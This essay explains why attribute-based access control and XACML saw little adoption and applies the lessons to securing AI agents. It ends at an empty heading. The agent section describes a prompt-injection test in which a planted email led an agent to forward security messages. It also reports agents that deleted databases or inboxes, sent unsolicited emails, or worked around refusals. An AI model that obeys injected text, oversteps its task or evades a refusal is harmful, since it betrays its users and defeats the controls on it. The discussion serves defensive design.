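# Why attribute-based access control struggled in practice, and what the security of AI agents can learn from it

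## What attribute-based access control is, and why AI agents raise it again

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what, such as which employee may open a file or which program may delete a database. An access-control policy is the set of rules that determine which requests a system allows. In attribute-based access control, or ABAC, these rules use attributes, which are recorded facts such as a user's department, a file's classification or the time of day. Its supporters expected ABAC to become the dominant method in business by 2020, but it did not. The reasons matter again now that people give AI agents access to their email, files and payments.

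A hospital rule shows how ABAC differs from other access control models. A nurse may read a patient's record if the nurse and the patient belong to the same ward and the nurse is on shift.

### Lists, roles, attributes and relationships

The simplest way to control access is a list. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines an access control list as a list of the principals who may use some object. A principal is whatever the system grants access to, usually a person and sometimes a program. In the hospital, each patient's record would carry the names of the nurses who may open it. The clerk who adds the names has to know and apply the same-ward rule, because the system doesn't store it. If a nurse moves to another ward with 25 patients, the clerk has to remove the nurse's name from the old ward's lists and add it to 25 others. Nobody is going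 to edit the lists at every change of shift, so in practice the shift condition isn't enforced.

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) is the standard account of ABAC, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-162. It says that list owners usually fail to remove names, and that users accumulate privileges over time. This runs against least privilege, the principle that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Unneeded access is called overprivilege.

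Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) point out in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that this method assumes the permissions a job needs change slowly, while people come and go quickly. The clerk assigns one role to a new nurse, and an auditor can look up that role to see what the nurse can do.

The hospital rule is hard to express with roles. A plain "nurse" role would open every ward's records, so the hospital needs a role for nurses on ward 7 and, because of the shift condition, another for nurses on ward 7 at night. With 20 wards, 3 shifts and 4 jobs, it needs 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 roles, and each new ward adds 12 more. Even then, a person or program has to switch the night roles on in the evening and off in the morning. Practitioners call this growth "role explosion", and Kuhn and colleagues write that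 it can produce thousands of roles in large organizations. *RABAC* (Jin, Sandhu and Krishnan, 2012) gives a worse hospital case. If doctors may view only their own patients' records, the standard role model needs a separate doctor role for every patient, all with nearly the same permissions.

With attributes, the hospital records wards and working hours as facts about people and records, and writes the rule once:

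```
allow read if staff.ward = record.ward and staff.on_shift = true
```

This rule covers 20 wards or 200, because it compares two values without naming either. If all four jobs have the same reading rights, it replaces 240 roles. If doctors may also write prescriptions, the hospital needs another rule or two. When a new nurse joins, the hospital assigns them a ward and adds them to the rota, but doesn't change the policy. Hu and colleagues count this among the main benefits of ABAC, since the owner of a record can give access to people they don't know. They define ABAC as a system that grants or denies a request based on the attributes of the subject (whoever is asking), the attributes of the object, current conditions, and policies written in those terms. Lists and roles are in some ways special cases, since a list is a rule over the single attribute "identity" and a role-based policy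 is a rule over "role".

The saving depends on how regular the hospital is. For *n* yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and Kuhn and colleagues note that in the worst case ABAC needs a rule for each of them, just as RBAC needs a role for each. Ten attributes could therefore require 1,024 rules or 1,024 roles. The ward rule avoids this because every ward follows the same pattern. If each ward had its own exceptions, those would need additional rules. As a compromise, Kuhn and colleagues suggest building roles from attributes that rarely change and using rules for the others. Four stable attributes and six changing ones would then need at most 16 roles and 64 rules.

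They also describe a trade-off that recurs in almost every later attempt at ABAC. A good set of roles can take months to work out, but it then makes it easy to see who may do what. Attribute rules are easy to write, but it can be impossible to tell from them what a given employee can access.

Relationship-based access control derives access from recorded relations, such as owner of a document or member of a group. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, takes the term from Gates and the idea from social networks, where a user can open a photo album to friends of friends. Unlike a role, which is a property of one person, a relation holds between two and can be chained with others. Relations also vary with the setting. In Fong's example, the same physician may be treating a patient in one medical case and only consulting in another, with different access in each. In the hospital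 rule, "same ward" is a rough stand-in for the relation that matters to the hospital, whether this nurse is looking after this patient. The distinction from ABAC is small, because an attribute can record a relation. Jin and colleagues, for example, solve their doctor-per-patient problem by giving each doctor an attribute that lists the doctor's patients.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a nurse on ward 7 tries to open a patient's record at 10:10 p.m. Hu and colleagues divide the work of controlling this access among four components, and XACML, the standard language for attribute policies, uses the same four.

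The records program contains an enforcement point, which intercepts the nurse's request before any data leaves the database and sends the decision point the user, the record and the requested action, "read". The decision point finds the rule for patient records and gets the three facts it needs to evaluate it from an attribute source, which NIST calls the "policy information point". The attribute source looks up the nurse's ward in the staff directory, the patient's ward in the admissions system and the night's staffing in the rota. The facts satisfy the rule, so the decision point returns "allow" and the enforcement point lets the record through. Someone wrote, tested and stored the rule weeks earlier in the fourth component, the policy administration point.

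All of this takes a fraction of a second if everything the components presuppose is in place, and they presuppose a good deal.

An enforcement point checks only the requests that pass through it, so the ward rule does not apply to a reporting tool that reads the same database by another route. Older programs also make their own access decisions, so somebody has to rebuild them. Hu and colleagues count this cost separately from the cost of buying and running the authorization system.

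The decision point needs rules in a form a machine can evaluate, and some way to settle conflicts between them. For example, a second hospital rule might close employees' medical records to their colleagues. If a nurse then becomes a patient on ward 7, the two rules give opposite answers about access to that nurse's record, and a further rule has to determine which one takes precedence.

The system depends mostly on its attribute source, so ward and shift data must be correct at the moment of the request. If two nurses swap shifts by telephone and nobody updates the rota, the nurse at the bedside is refused access and the one at home keeps it. Hu and colleagues warn of "unexpected but inevitable denials of access" to people doing critical work. They also warn that stored copies of attributes speed up decisions but go stale, so someone who changed ward in the morning may keep the old access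 until the next refresh. Different offices are responsible for different facts, and two organizations may call the same job "Job Lead" and "Task Lead". Users must also be able to change their attributes only through proper channels, since anyone who can edit their own ward can gain access to any ward. NIST later issued a guide about attributes alone, which according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, covers their preparation, veracity, security, readiness and management.

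Policy administration requires someone who can state the rules, and often nobody can. Hu and colleagues describe data owners who decide each request by asking themselves whether they know the person or the person's organization, and then add a name to a list. Their criteria aren't written down anywhere. Such an organization has to work out what its policy is before it can translate it into ABAC.

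Attribute rules also make policies harder to audit. Some regulations require a policy audit, which means finding out, before any request is made, who can do what under a policy and whether that is intended. An auditor can read who has access from an access list, but Hu and colleagues concede that attribute rules may require simulating the request for every known user. A hospital with 2,000 staff and 600 patients would need 1.2 million simulated reads, and the result would be out of date at the next change of shift. In a guide meant to help agencies deploy ABAC, Hu and colleagues write that its costs may exceed its benefits in the long term, and they recommend starting with objects that are already well defined and documented.

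### AI agents

ABAC does not require the user to be human. Hu and colleagues allow for "non-person entities" that act for a person or an organization, and they expected these to play a larger role as automation grew. Their examples are network switches, server processes and workstations, whose jobs someone fixed in advance.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent follows. A control program gives the model the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a tool call, a request to take one action, such as sending an email with given recipients and text. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and repeats the process until the model signals that the task is complete. Because nobody writes the sequence of steps beforehand,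 agents are useful for open-ended tasks but hard to restrict.

The results an agent gets from its tools may contain text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) defines the attack by its goal of getting the agent to make one or more tool calls that serve the attacker, alongside the user's goal or against it. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested a mild version by putting an email in a user's mailbox that asked the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain address. An agent with no restrictions forwarded the messages even when its user had only asked it to categorize emails.

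Agents also make harmful mistakes when no one is attacking them. Tiffany and colleagues mention agents that emptied inboxes and deleted production databases. Another agent failed to find something on a website, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. They write that even state-of-the-art safeguards remain vulnerable to injection.

As in the hospital, the obvious remedy is to put an enforcement point between the agent and its tools and check every tool call against a policy. The hard part is deciding what the policy should allow. Tiffany and colleagues use the example of a tool that sends money. The agent should call it if the user has asked for a refund to the person who sent money last week, but the same call would be theft if the user has asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule must either permit the tool, which lets an attacker steal money during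 the inbox summary, or forbid it, which prevents the refund.

In ABAC's terms, the user, account and action are the same in both cases, but the task differs. No staff directory or rota records the task, which appears only in the request the user just typed. For the refund, even that request is incomplete, because the agent learns the recipient and amount only when it reads the transaction history.

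Hospitals tolerate similar overprivilege. The ward rule lets a nurse read a neighbour's record out of curiosity, and the hospital relies on training and the threat of dismissal to deter this. But a nurse who finds the line "send this file to the following address" in a patient's letter will not send the file. An agent might, which would let a stranger exploit the agent's excess privileges.

There is a little evidence that fixed rules work badly. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 file and email tasks, with five trials. Without any policy, it completed 14 on average. Under a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail, it completed none, as expected, since all 20 tasks required some change. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion was more informative. It reduced the average to 12.2 tasks and still did not stop the inappropriate actions.

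Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed policies suit an agent with a single purpose, and Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to keep expert-written rules or a request for confirmation for risky actions such as unlocking a door. For general-purpose agents, though, both papers have a language model write a new policy for each task, so the questions one would ask about a hospital's policy are also worth asking about the model's.

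### Four questions

Whoever writes the policy for the ward rule has to understand the hospital's practice, be able to express it in the policy language and have the authority to do so. Such people are scarce. Tsai and Bagdasarian remark that a personal security expert for every task an agent performs would be ideal, but this is impractical.

Checking an access policy means comparing what the responsible people want allowed (the intended policy) with what the system's rules allow (the implemented policy). This takes someone who can read the rules and knows what was wanted. When a model writes the rules, such a person may never look at them.

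Policy validity means only that a policy passes its language's own checker, so a valid policy can still make wrong decisions. If "and" were changed to "or" in the ward rule, the checker would still accept it, but every nurse on shift would gain access to every record in the building. Decision agreement, the share of test requests on which the policy gives the expected answer, is a better measure of how often a policy is wrong. However, it counts all errors equally, even though a wrong "allow" exposes a patient's record and a wrong "deny" can keep a nurse from it in an emergency.

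A hospital that adopts attribute-based access control pays for the software, and also for the less visible work of rebuilding old programs, keeping the rota accurate to the hour and helping people the rules lock out by mistake. With an agent, the user waits while a model writes the policy, which can take seconds for each task, and loses the work if the policy turns out to be too strict for the agent to finish the task.

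## XACML, the standard language for attribute policies

The one-line ward rule doesn't specify where a program should find "staff.ward", what it should do if the rota has no entry for the nurse, or which rule takes precedence if another one gives the opposite answer. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard that settles these points. OASIS, a consortium that publishes open standards for software, issued version 1.0 in February 2003.

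*eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017) describes the problem the language was meant to solve. In a large company, the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments each control part of the security policy, while the mail server, the remote-access system and other programs enforce it in different ways. Changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and nobody can see all the safeguards at once. A common language would let the company write its policy in one form for all these systems. OASIS chose XML, a text format that wraps each piece of data in named tags, because it was easy to extend and all the main software vendors supported it.

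### Rules and the four answers

The basic unit of XACML is the rule, which has a target, a condition and an effect. The target specifies which requests the rule applies to, such as attempts to read a patient record. The condition is a finer test, such as whether the nurse making the request is on shift and belongs to the same ward as the patient. The effect is either Permit or Deny.

A policy contains rules, and a policy set contains policies or other policy sets, so several offices can write their policies separately. The nursing office could maintain a policy with the ward rule, the legal department could maintain another on staff privacy, and a policy set would contain both. Policies and policy sets have targets too, so a decision point with thousands of policies can skip those irrelevant to the request. Each also specifies a combining algorithm, which turns the results of its parts into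 one result.

A decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable, or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that nothing in the policy matched the request. Indeterminate means that the decision point could not complete the evaluation, for instance because an attribute was missing.

A rule whose condition is false returns NotApplicable, not Deny. If a nurse from ward 8 asks for a record on ward 7, the ward rule doesn't refuse the request, so the refusal has to come from a separate Deny rule, the combining algorithm or the enforcement point. OASIS defines a "deny-biased" enforcement point, which opens the record only on Permit, and a "permit-biased" one, which blocks it only on Deny. It also defines a "base" enforcement point but leaves its behaviour after NotApplicable or Indeterminate undefined, so whoever programs it has to choose.

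OASIS advises policy writers to add a policy that denies whatever the others don't cover. Many web servers instead treat NotApplicable as permission. This is risky because one web address can have several spellings. A rule that blocks `/records/` may fail to match `/%72ecords/`, and the server then delivers the page.

The standard contradicts its own definition of a permit-biased enforcement point. In its security notes, OASIS writes that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a mathematical definition of XACML 3.0, warned that defining a standard in English paragraphs "leads to misinterpretation and ambiguity".

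### When two rules conflict

The hospital's staff-privacy rule, which closes employees' records to their colleagues, fits on one line too:

```
deny read if record.patient_is_staff = true
```

The staff-privacy rule conflicts with the ward rule when a ward 7 nurse is admitted there as a patient. If a colleague on shift tries to open the nurse's record, the ward rule returns Permit and the staff-privacy rule returns Deny.

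A single Permit opens the record if the policy uses the permit-overrides algorithm, while a single Deny keeps it closed if the policy uses deny-overrides. The two versions of the policy have identical rules and differ only in the algorithm named in the opening tag.

The hospital probably wants to stop staff from reading a colleague's chart unless they are treating that colleague. Permit-overrides makes the staff-privacy rule useless wherever the ward rule applies, and deny-overrides stops the people treating the injured nurse from reading the chart. No combining algorithm can supply the exception for treating staff, so somebody has to notice that it is missing and write it.

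Version 3.0 has eight current combining algorithms and keeps four older ones for compatibility. Under first-applicable, the decision point checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies, so swapping two rules can change the outcome. Only-one-applicable works on policies and returns Indeterminate if more than one applies. Deny-unless-permit always returns a definite answer, because anything other than a Permit becomes a Deny. It still allows access to the injured nurse's record, because the ward rule returns a Permit. Companies can also define their own algorithms.

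This flexibility makes policies harder to audit. To tell whether the staff-privacy rule protects anybody, an auditor must also know the combining algorithm of its policy and of every policy set above it. In Cedar, a later language from Amazon, policy authors can't choose the algorithm, and a prohibition always overrides a permission.

### When the shift is missing

Now suppose the rota system fails at 10:10 p.m. The decision point looks up whether the nurse is on shift and gets no value. In XACML, each reference to an attribute has a setting called MustBePresent. If the policy author has set it to true, the missing value makes the rule Indeterminate. The table shows what the two algorithms do in that case. It also covers the opposite failure, in which the hospital has no record of whether the patient is an employee.

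| Situation | Ward rule | Staff-privacy rule | Permit-overrides | Deny-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient, nurse on shift | Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit |
| Patient is a colleague, nurse on shift | Permit | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| Ordinary patient, shift unknown | Indeterminate | NotApplicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Patient is a colleague, shift unknown | Indeterminate | Deny | Indeterminate | Deny |
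| Unknown whether patient is staff, nurse on shift | Permit | Indeterminate | Permit | Indeterminate |

For an ordinary patient, when the nurse's shift is unknown, both algorithms return Indeterminate. A deny-biased enforcement point then refuses a nurse at the bedside. A permit-biased one opens the record to her, but with this policy it would also open it to nurses from every other ward, whether or not the rota is available.

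When MustBePresent is false, which is the default, the decision point treats the missing attribute as an empty collection of values. If the author tests the shift in the rule's target, the empty collection does not match, and the rule is NotApplicable. If the author tests it in the condition with a function that requires exactly one value, the result is Indeterminate again. Two people can therefore encode the same English sentence as valid policies that give different results when the rota fails.

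This difference rarely matters for a Permit rule, because a deny-biased enforcement point refuses access either way. It can matter a great deal for a Deny rule, because a missing fact can remove the prohibition without anyone noticing. Suppose the staff-privacy rule tests "patient is staff" in its target, with the default setting, and an admissions clerk forgets to fill in that field. The rule becomes NotApplicable, only the ward rule's Permit remains, and the record opens even under deny-overrides.

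OASIS also warns about rules that make an exception to a wider permission. Its example is a company that lets every vice president except Joe see unpublished financial data, because his title is ceremonial and he can be indiscreet. OASIS keeps such rules in the language because they can be very efficient, but recommends avoiding them if possible.

### The XML

In XACML, the comparison `staff.ward = record.ward` looks like this:

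```xml
<Apply FunctionId="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:function:string-equal">
  <Apply FunctionId="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:function:string-one-and-only">
    <AttributeDesignator
      AttributeId="urn:example:hospital:staff-ward"
      Category="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:subject-category:access-subject"
      MustBePresent="true"
      DataType="http://www.w3.org/2001/XMLSchema#string"/>
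  </Apply>
  <Apply FunctionId="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:function:string-one-and-only">
    <AttributeDesignator
      AttributeId="urn:example:hospital:record-ward"
      Category="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:3.0:attribute-category:resource"
      MustBePresent="true"
      DataType="http://www.w3.org/2001/XMLSchema#string"/>
  </Apply>
</Apply>
```

These 16 lines cover half of the condition and leave out the shift test, the target and the surrounding policy. OASIS's introductory example takes 39 lines to let anyone with an email address at a certain company perform any action.

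Some of the length is useful. The long names prevent two organizations from using "ward" for different things, and the data types let a checker catch a comparison between a date and a name before the policy goes live. The function "string-one-and-only" is there because an attribute in XACML can have several values, but it is easy to misuse. A nurse who covers wards 7 and 8 has two values for "staff-ward", so this version of the rule produces an error, although the hospital surely wanted the nurse to have access to both wards. XACML has functions that handle multiple values properly, but whoever writes the policy has to know they exist and think of the nurse with two wards.

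OASIS's example also repeats the rule in plain English inside a description tag, which has no effect on the decision. A manager reviewing the policy will tend to read the English, while the decision point evaluates the rest. If a later edit changes only one of them, the implemented policy will no longer match the intended one.

Software can hide most of this. Axiomatics, which sells XACML products, supports a shorter notation called ALFA. But a shorter notation would not have helped with the broken leg or the missing rota entry, because those difficulties come from the logic.

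### From version 1.0 to the dispute of 2013

OASIS published version 1.1 in August 2003 and version 2.0 in 2005. Vendors showed that their products could work together, for example at OASIS's demonstration in London in 2008. Version 3.0 took much longer. OASIS records on the committee's page that it won an award at the European Identity Conference in Munich in May 2011, but it didn't become a standard until 22 January 2013.

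Less than four months later, the research firm Forrester predicted that XACML was "largely dead" or would be "transformed into access control". KuppingerCole, another analyst firm, replied that the second half made no sense, because XACML already was access control. The news site The Register described the quarrel between Forrester and a third firm, Gartner, in *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language*, and admitted that it had mentioned XACML only once in its history.

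Forrester based its prediction on conversations with vendors and customers and gave no figures. Few of its seven reasons had much to do with XML.

The costliest problem was that companies would have to rebuild their existing programs to send each request to a decision point. Forrester wrote that most could not do this, and that nobody understood the access decisions in some mainframe programs well enough to replace them. KuppingerCole defended XACML but agreed that the approach requires changes to application code and to the way developers think, which it called "a long journey". Any external authorization service has the same problem, whatever its policy format.

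The lack of vendor support was a similar problem. According to Forrester, no software library existed for building enforcement points, and the big packaged-software makers had not opened their products to access decisions made elsewhere. Replacing the built-in access control of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, therefore required a one-off project. Gartner answered that some vendors could translate XACML into the access rules built into Windows. KuppingerCole blamed SharePoint's security model and argued that a standard would spare software makers from building a separate connector for each authorization product. This is a good argument for a standard, but it doesn't show that software makers were using one.

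Forrester's complaint about unexplained denials is about the architecture. A user wants to know why a program refused a request, but the enforcement point receives only the result of a complicated evaluation done elsewhere. XACML does allow explanations. A policy writer can attach "advice", extra information about a decision, and a decision point may list the attributes it was missing. But somebody has to write the advice, enforcement points may ignore it, and OASIS lets the decision point withhold the list for security reasons. In the hospital, the locked-out nurse would probably see "access denied" and call the help desk, which wouldn't know the reason either.

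Separating the enforcement point from the decision point also adds network delay. Forrester considered XACML unusable in the cloud if a long-distance connection lay between the two. It conceded that some products put both in the same place. This shortens the delay, but the attributes may still be far away.

Forrester also wrote that XACML assumed a company that manages all its users in one central directory, while real companies increasingly dealt with outsiders. This criticism of XACML seems unfair, because its rules can specify who must have issued an attribute. It is a fairer criticism of attribute-based access control in general, since a hospital that gives agency nurses access has to trust the agency's records about them.

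Only the comparison with OAuth comes close to a complaint about XML. OAuth is a standard that lets one program use a person's account in another, for example to fetch photos for printing. Forrester wrote that OAuth's simplicity had made it the usual choice for mobile applications, but admitted that it could not do everything XACML did. Gartner expected a lighter web interface to make XACML relevant again.

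Forrester's remaining reason was low adoption, which is as much a result of the others as a cause. The best explanation of how it came about is a first-hand one from Chris Swan, who worked in IT research and development at Credit Suisse when the bank gave seed funding to Securent, one of the first companies to build a major XACML product. In *Authorization* (2013), a blog post from the weeks of the dispute, he writes that the bank's developers treated access control as an afterthought, and auditors would find it inadequate a couple of years after a program went live. Each program usually kept its permissions in its own database table, which made it hard to keep incompatible duties apart. The bank wanted one access control service for all its programs and offered a large application as a trial.

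In 2008 Swan hoped that such services would become as common as company directories like Microsoft's Active Directory. By 2013 he thought this would probably never happen. Securent's product stopped advancing after Cisco bought the company, and its competitors no longer had to hurry. Software makers also had little reason to help. A bank with thousands of programs needs a central service, but a maker with one program does not, and the makers saw no service worth supporting. Without their support, companies had less reason to buy one. Active Directory avoided this problem because almost every company needed it for Windows desktops anyway. Many programs also managed with coarse permissions, and where a company did need finer ones, an in-house service was often good enough.

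Swan writes from the perspective of one bank, but he had helped to start the business and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. His explanation is largely economic and would be the same if XACML had used another syntax.

It also weakens KuppingerCole's strongest argument, that a company without a standard might be locked into one vendor's product for 30 or 40 years. That risk is real, but XACML protected against it only in part. XACML can require an enforcement point to carry out an extra action, such as emailing the patient after a doctor changes a record. OASIS did not standardize these actions, so the policy writer and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on each one. The core standard also does not prescribe how the components exchange messages. Swan had complained in 2008 that XACML was a format without an interface, and he believed that an open programming interface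 had solved this the following year. In 2026, another standards body was still working on the problem.

### XACML and AuthZEN in 2026

The XACML committee has concentrated on the language. In OASIS's *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML*, two of its members set out to make XACML simpler and accessible to a wider audience, mainly by ending its dependence on XML. The result is OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft dated 18 February that defines the logic of policies but not their syntax. A companion draft, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), now covers only the XML syntax, and another covers JSON, the compact data format that most web services use.

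ACAL merges policies and policy sets into one structure. Rules have conditions but no targets, so an author no longer has to choose where to test the shift. Short names can replace the long identifiers, and MustBePresent has a new default, so authors can usually leave it out. These changes would shorten the ward rule considerably and remove one way of getting it wrong. ACAL keeps the four answers and the main combining algorithms, so whether the injured nurse's record opens still depends on which algorithm the author chooses.

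The committee is very small. OASIS's *Minutes 26 June TC Meeting* (2025) lists four voting members, but the long-serving co-chair, Hal Lockhart, then retired. The three remaining members, two of whom edit the drafts, all voted to send them to a 30-day public review, according to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026). Companies also seem to have made little use of parts of the old language. In OASIS's *Minutes for 18 September 2025 XACML TC Meeting* (2025), the members agreed to remove the parameters for combining algorithms because they knew of no current implementation.

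The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group standardizes the interface that XACML left open, the messages between enforcement points and decision points. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* explains that an enforcement point built for Open Policy Agent, another decision engine, does not work with a XACML decision point, and one built for XACML does not work with Open Policy Agent. A developer who chooses one is therefore largely stuck with it. Under AuthZEN, every enforcement point describes a request in the same way, by its subject, action, resource and context.

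The OpenID Foundation's members approved the final version of this standard by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026), the Foundation's announcement of 12 January. Axiomatics offers a translation between AuthZEN and XACML's web interface, so a company can connect new programs to old policies. The libraries that Forrester said were missing in 2013 are also appearing. Foojay's *An Introduction to OpenID AuthZEN and authzen-enforcer, a Java SDK* (2026) presents one for Java programs, with the open-source identity server Keycloak as the decision point.

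AuthZEN makes the requests portable but not the policies. A hospital that switches from Open Policy Agent to a XACML product could keep its enforcement points but would have to rewrite the ward rule. The hospital also still has to add an enforcement point to each old program, but only once.

In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two newer AuthZEN drafts that deal with AI agents. One describes how tools can specify which authorization check each call requires, initially for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to software. The other covers requests that a policy can't allow yet. For example, if an agent tries to pay a supplier more than a set amount, the decision point can indicate that the payment needs a manager's approval. The agent keeps a reference to the pending request. After the manager approves it through the company's usual process,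 the decision point evaluates the policy again before any money moves.

This would give the agent the explanation that XACML's users often didn't get. Nick Davis, a vice president at the identity company Okta, argues in the announcement that agents need an explanation because they now respond to a refusal by working around it "in increasingly complex ways". A nurse who saw "access denied" would more likely have called the help desk than looked for a workaround.

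## The US government's programme to spread attribute-based access control

While analysts argued about whether XACML was dead, the US government was trying to get its agencies to adopt attribute-based access control. It wanted them to share information with people in other agencies whom they had never registered, which is hard to do with access control lists or roles.

The programme grew out of an identity roadmap. The Federal CIO Council, which brings together the agencies' chief information officers, published the second version, *Federal Identity, Credential, and Access Management (FICAM) Roadmap and Implementation Guidance*, in 2011. NIST's SP 800-162 (Hu and colleagues) says that this version recommended ABAC for sharing information between "diverse and disparate organizations".

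The roadmap's comparison of access control models is much less favourable to ABAC. The Federal CIO Council notes that ABAC requires no advance knowledge of the people asking for access and suits agencies where staff come and go. But it also says that ABAC takes a long time to set up, because someone has to correlate attributes from several sources for every potential user. Those sources may contradict each other, and common operating systems don't support ABAC. The Council tells agencies to choose whichever model or combination fits their needs, and adds that roles are often precise enough. The White House budget office required agencies to align with the roadmap, but an agency could apparently do that and keep using roles.

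In December 2012, a national strategy made it a priority to extend the roadmap to federal networks at every level of classification, but the government still had no agreed definition of ABAC. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, pointed out in 2013 that developers had been building ABAC systems without common requirements since XACML appeared ten years earlier. SP 800-162 supplied the definition in January 2014, along with the warnings about cost and auditing described earlier.

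The programme's emphasis on sharing affected what came later. ABAC has the greatest advantage over roles when users come from outside the organization, but those are also the users the organization knows least about.

### The practice guide

NIST next tried to show that ABAC could be built from products already on sale. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a laboratory that assembles example systems for companies to copy, published the first draft of a practice guide on 29 September 2015. The executive summary, NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control*, gives the example of an orthopedist who travels to a neighbouring state after a mass-casualty event. The hospital there has no record of her, but its rules give her access to patient records and to the radiology and pharmacy ordering systems because of her employer, specialty and certifications.

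Fisher, Brickman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Attribute Based Access Control*, the second draft of the main volume, why the laboratory built its own system. When they asked vendors and identity experts about ABAC, they heard of many technologies and standards but "very few implementations". Their system connects two imaginary organizations, one that employs the user and one that owns the documents she wants to read.

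| Job | Product |
|---|---|
| Holding the documents and their attributes | Microsoft SharePoint |
| Holding the user's attributes | Microsoft Active Directory |
| Enforcement point | NextLabs Entitlement Management |
| Decision point | NextLabs Policy Controller |
| Writing and storing policies | NextLabs Control Center |
| Passing attributes between the organizations | PingFederate, one copy at each |
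| Second login step, facts about the user's device and location | RSA Adaptive Authentication |
| Network login | Cisco Identity Services Engine |
| Certificates for encrypted connections | Symantec Managed PKI Service |

The user logs on to her network and tries to open a document. SharePoint doesn't recognize her, so it redirects her browser through its own copy of PingFederate to her employer's copy. Her employer's system checks her password, and the RSA product sends a text message to her phone and records her location, operating system and installed security updates. PingFederate combines these facts with her entry in Active Directory and sends them back to SharePoint through her browser. From then on, the NextLabs enforcement point intercepts each request, adds the document's attributes and sends it to the decision point for a decision.

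When a rule needs a fact that the employer didn't send, the decision point starts a second procedure, which Fisher and colleagues describe in 13 steps. The request passes through a plug-in, a broker that translates it into another format, and both copies of PingFederate, and the answer returns the same way. To save time, the system keeps one copy of the answer for two seconds and another for up to a day or so, and the second copy can become outdated in that time.

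The system worked, but it had only one enforcement point, guarding one document library, and the laboratory could not reproduce the number of requests a large company would generate. Fisher and colleagues say they invented the policies and attribute values as examples, and they tell adopters to work out their own. They did not build a personnel database because they assumed the adopter already had one with valid identities. The two organizations in their setup trusted each other completely. A real organization would also have to label each of its old documents with attributes, which they concede may be a technical and operational challenge.

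The guide explained in detail how to connect the products but left adopters to supply the policies, the facts and the trust, which SP 800-162 had described as the difficult parts. It is hard to see how NIST could promise in the summary that ABAC would bring its benefits "without burdening administrators or users".

The committee responsible for XACML had a different complaint, that NIST's architecture depended on particular products. Lockhart and Parducci's *Comment on NIST SP 1800-3b from the OASIS XACML TC* asked NIST in December 2015 to add an architecture that did not, so that readers could build the same system from other products. The second draft, dated 20 September 2017, discusses the general design choices in prose, but its architecture still consists of specific products.

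NIST accepted comments on the second draft of the guide until 20 October 2017 but never published a final version. In a note dated 22 July 2022 on the page for the draft by Fisher and colleagues, NIST said it had "ceased further development" but gave no reason.

### The forecast for 2020

The 2015 summary also contains the best-known prediction about ABAC. NIST quotes the research firm Gartner as expecting 70% of enterprises to use it by 2020 "as the dominant mechanism to protect critical assets", up from less than 5%. The forecast comes from a Gartner report on the market for cloud-based security services. Immediately after quoting the forecast, NIST says that adoption has been slow, and Fisher and colleagues repeated this in 2017.

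Nobody seems to have measured exactly what Gartner predicted, but the available evidence points the same way. In *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (June 2019), Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn described role-based access control as perhaps the most deployed scheme and ABAC as "an emerging alternative". All three had worked on SP 800-162 and had no obvious reason to play down ABAC, but they gave no figures.

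The figures come from companies that sell authorization software. *The State of Authorization* (2025) is a survey of more than 200 developers by Permit.io, whose product supports rules based on roles, relationships and attributes. *34 Role-Based Access Control in APIs Statistics Every Enterprise Should Know*, from another vendor, DreamFactory, gives Permit.io's result for current use of roles as 86.6%, but describes the developers as "organizations". DreamFactory's *45 RBAC Implementation Statistics Every Enterprise Should Know in 2026* puts the share who have tried ABAC at 41.5%.

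These numbers aren't a direct test of Gartner's forecast, because a developer can use roles and attributes in the same program, and because Permit.io surveyed people with practical experience of building authorization. Those people probably know the alternatives to roles better than most, so if fewer than half of them had even tried ABAC by 2025, it is very unlikely that 70% of enterprises relied mainly on it in 2020. Permit.io has an interest in showing that companies have outgrown roles, so its finding that roles still dominate is more believable than its finding that more than half of the developers plan to adopt finer-grained authorization within a year.

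NextLabs, which supplied the decision point for NIST's laboratory, claims on its website that ABAC has reached "mass adoption". It cites NIST's reference design as evidence, but NIST developed that design because adoption was slow.

The evidence from the military is more mixed. *Presentation 9. Attribute assurance for attribute based access control* (2014), a conference abstract, describes ABAC as the preferred method in the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The department's network agency, DISA, ran a shared service with ready-made enforcement and decision points and a source of attributes, so that each military organization did not have to build its own. DISA's *OS ABAC*, an archived page about the service, says it was due to close on 30 September 2016 but doesn't explain why. DISA was waiting for its customers to move elsewhere first, so they may well have gone on using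 ABAC in another form.

### Seven obstacles

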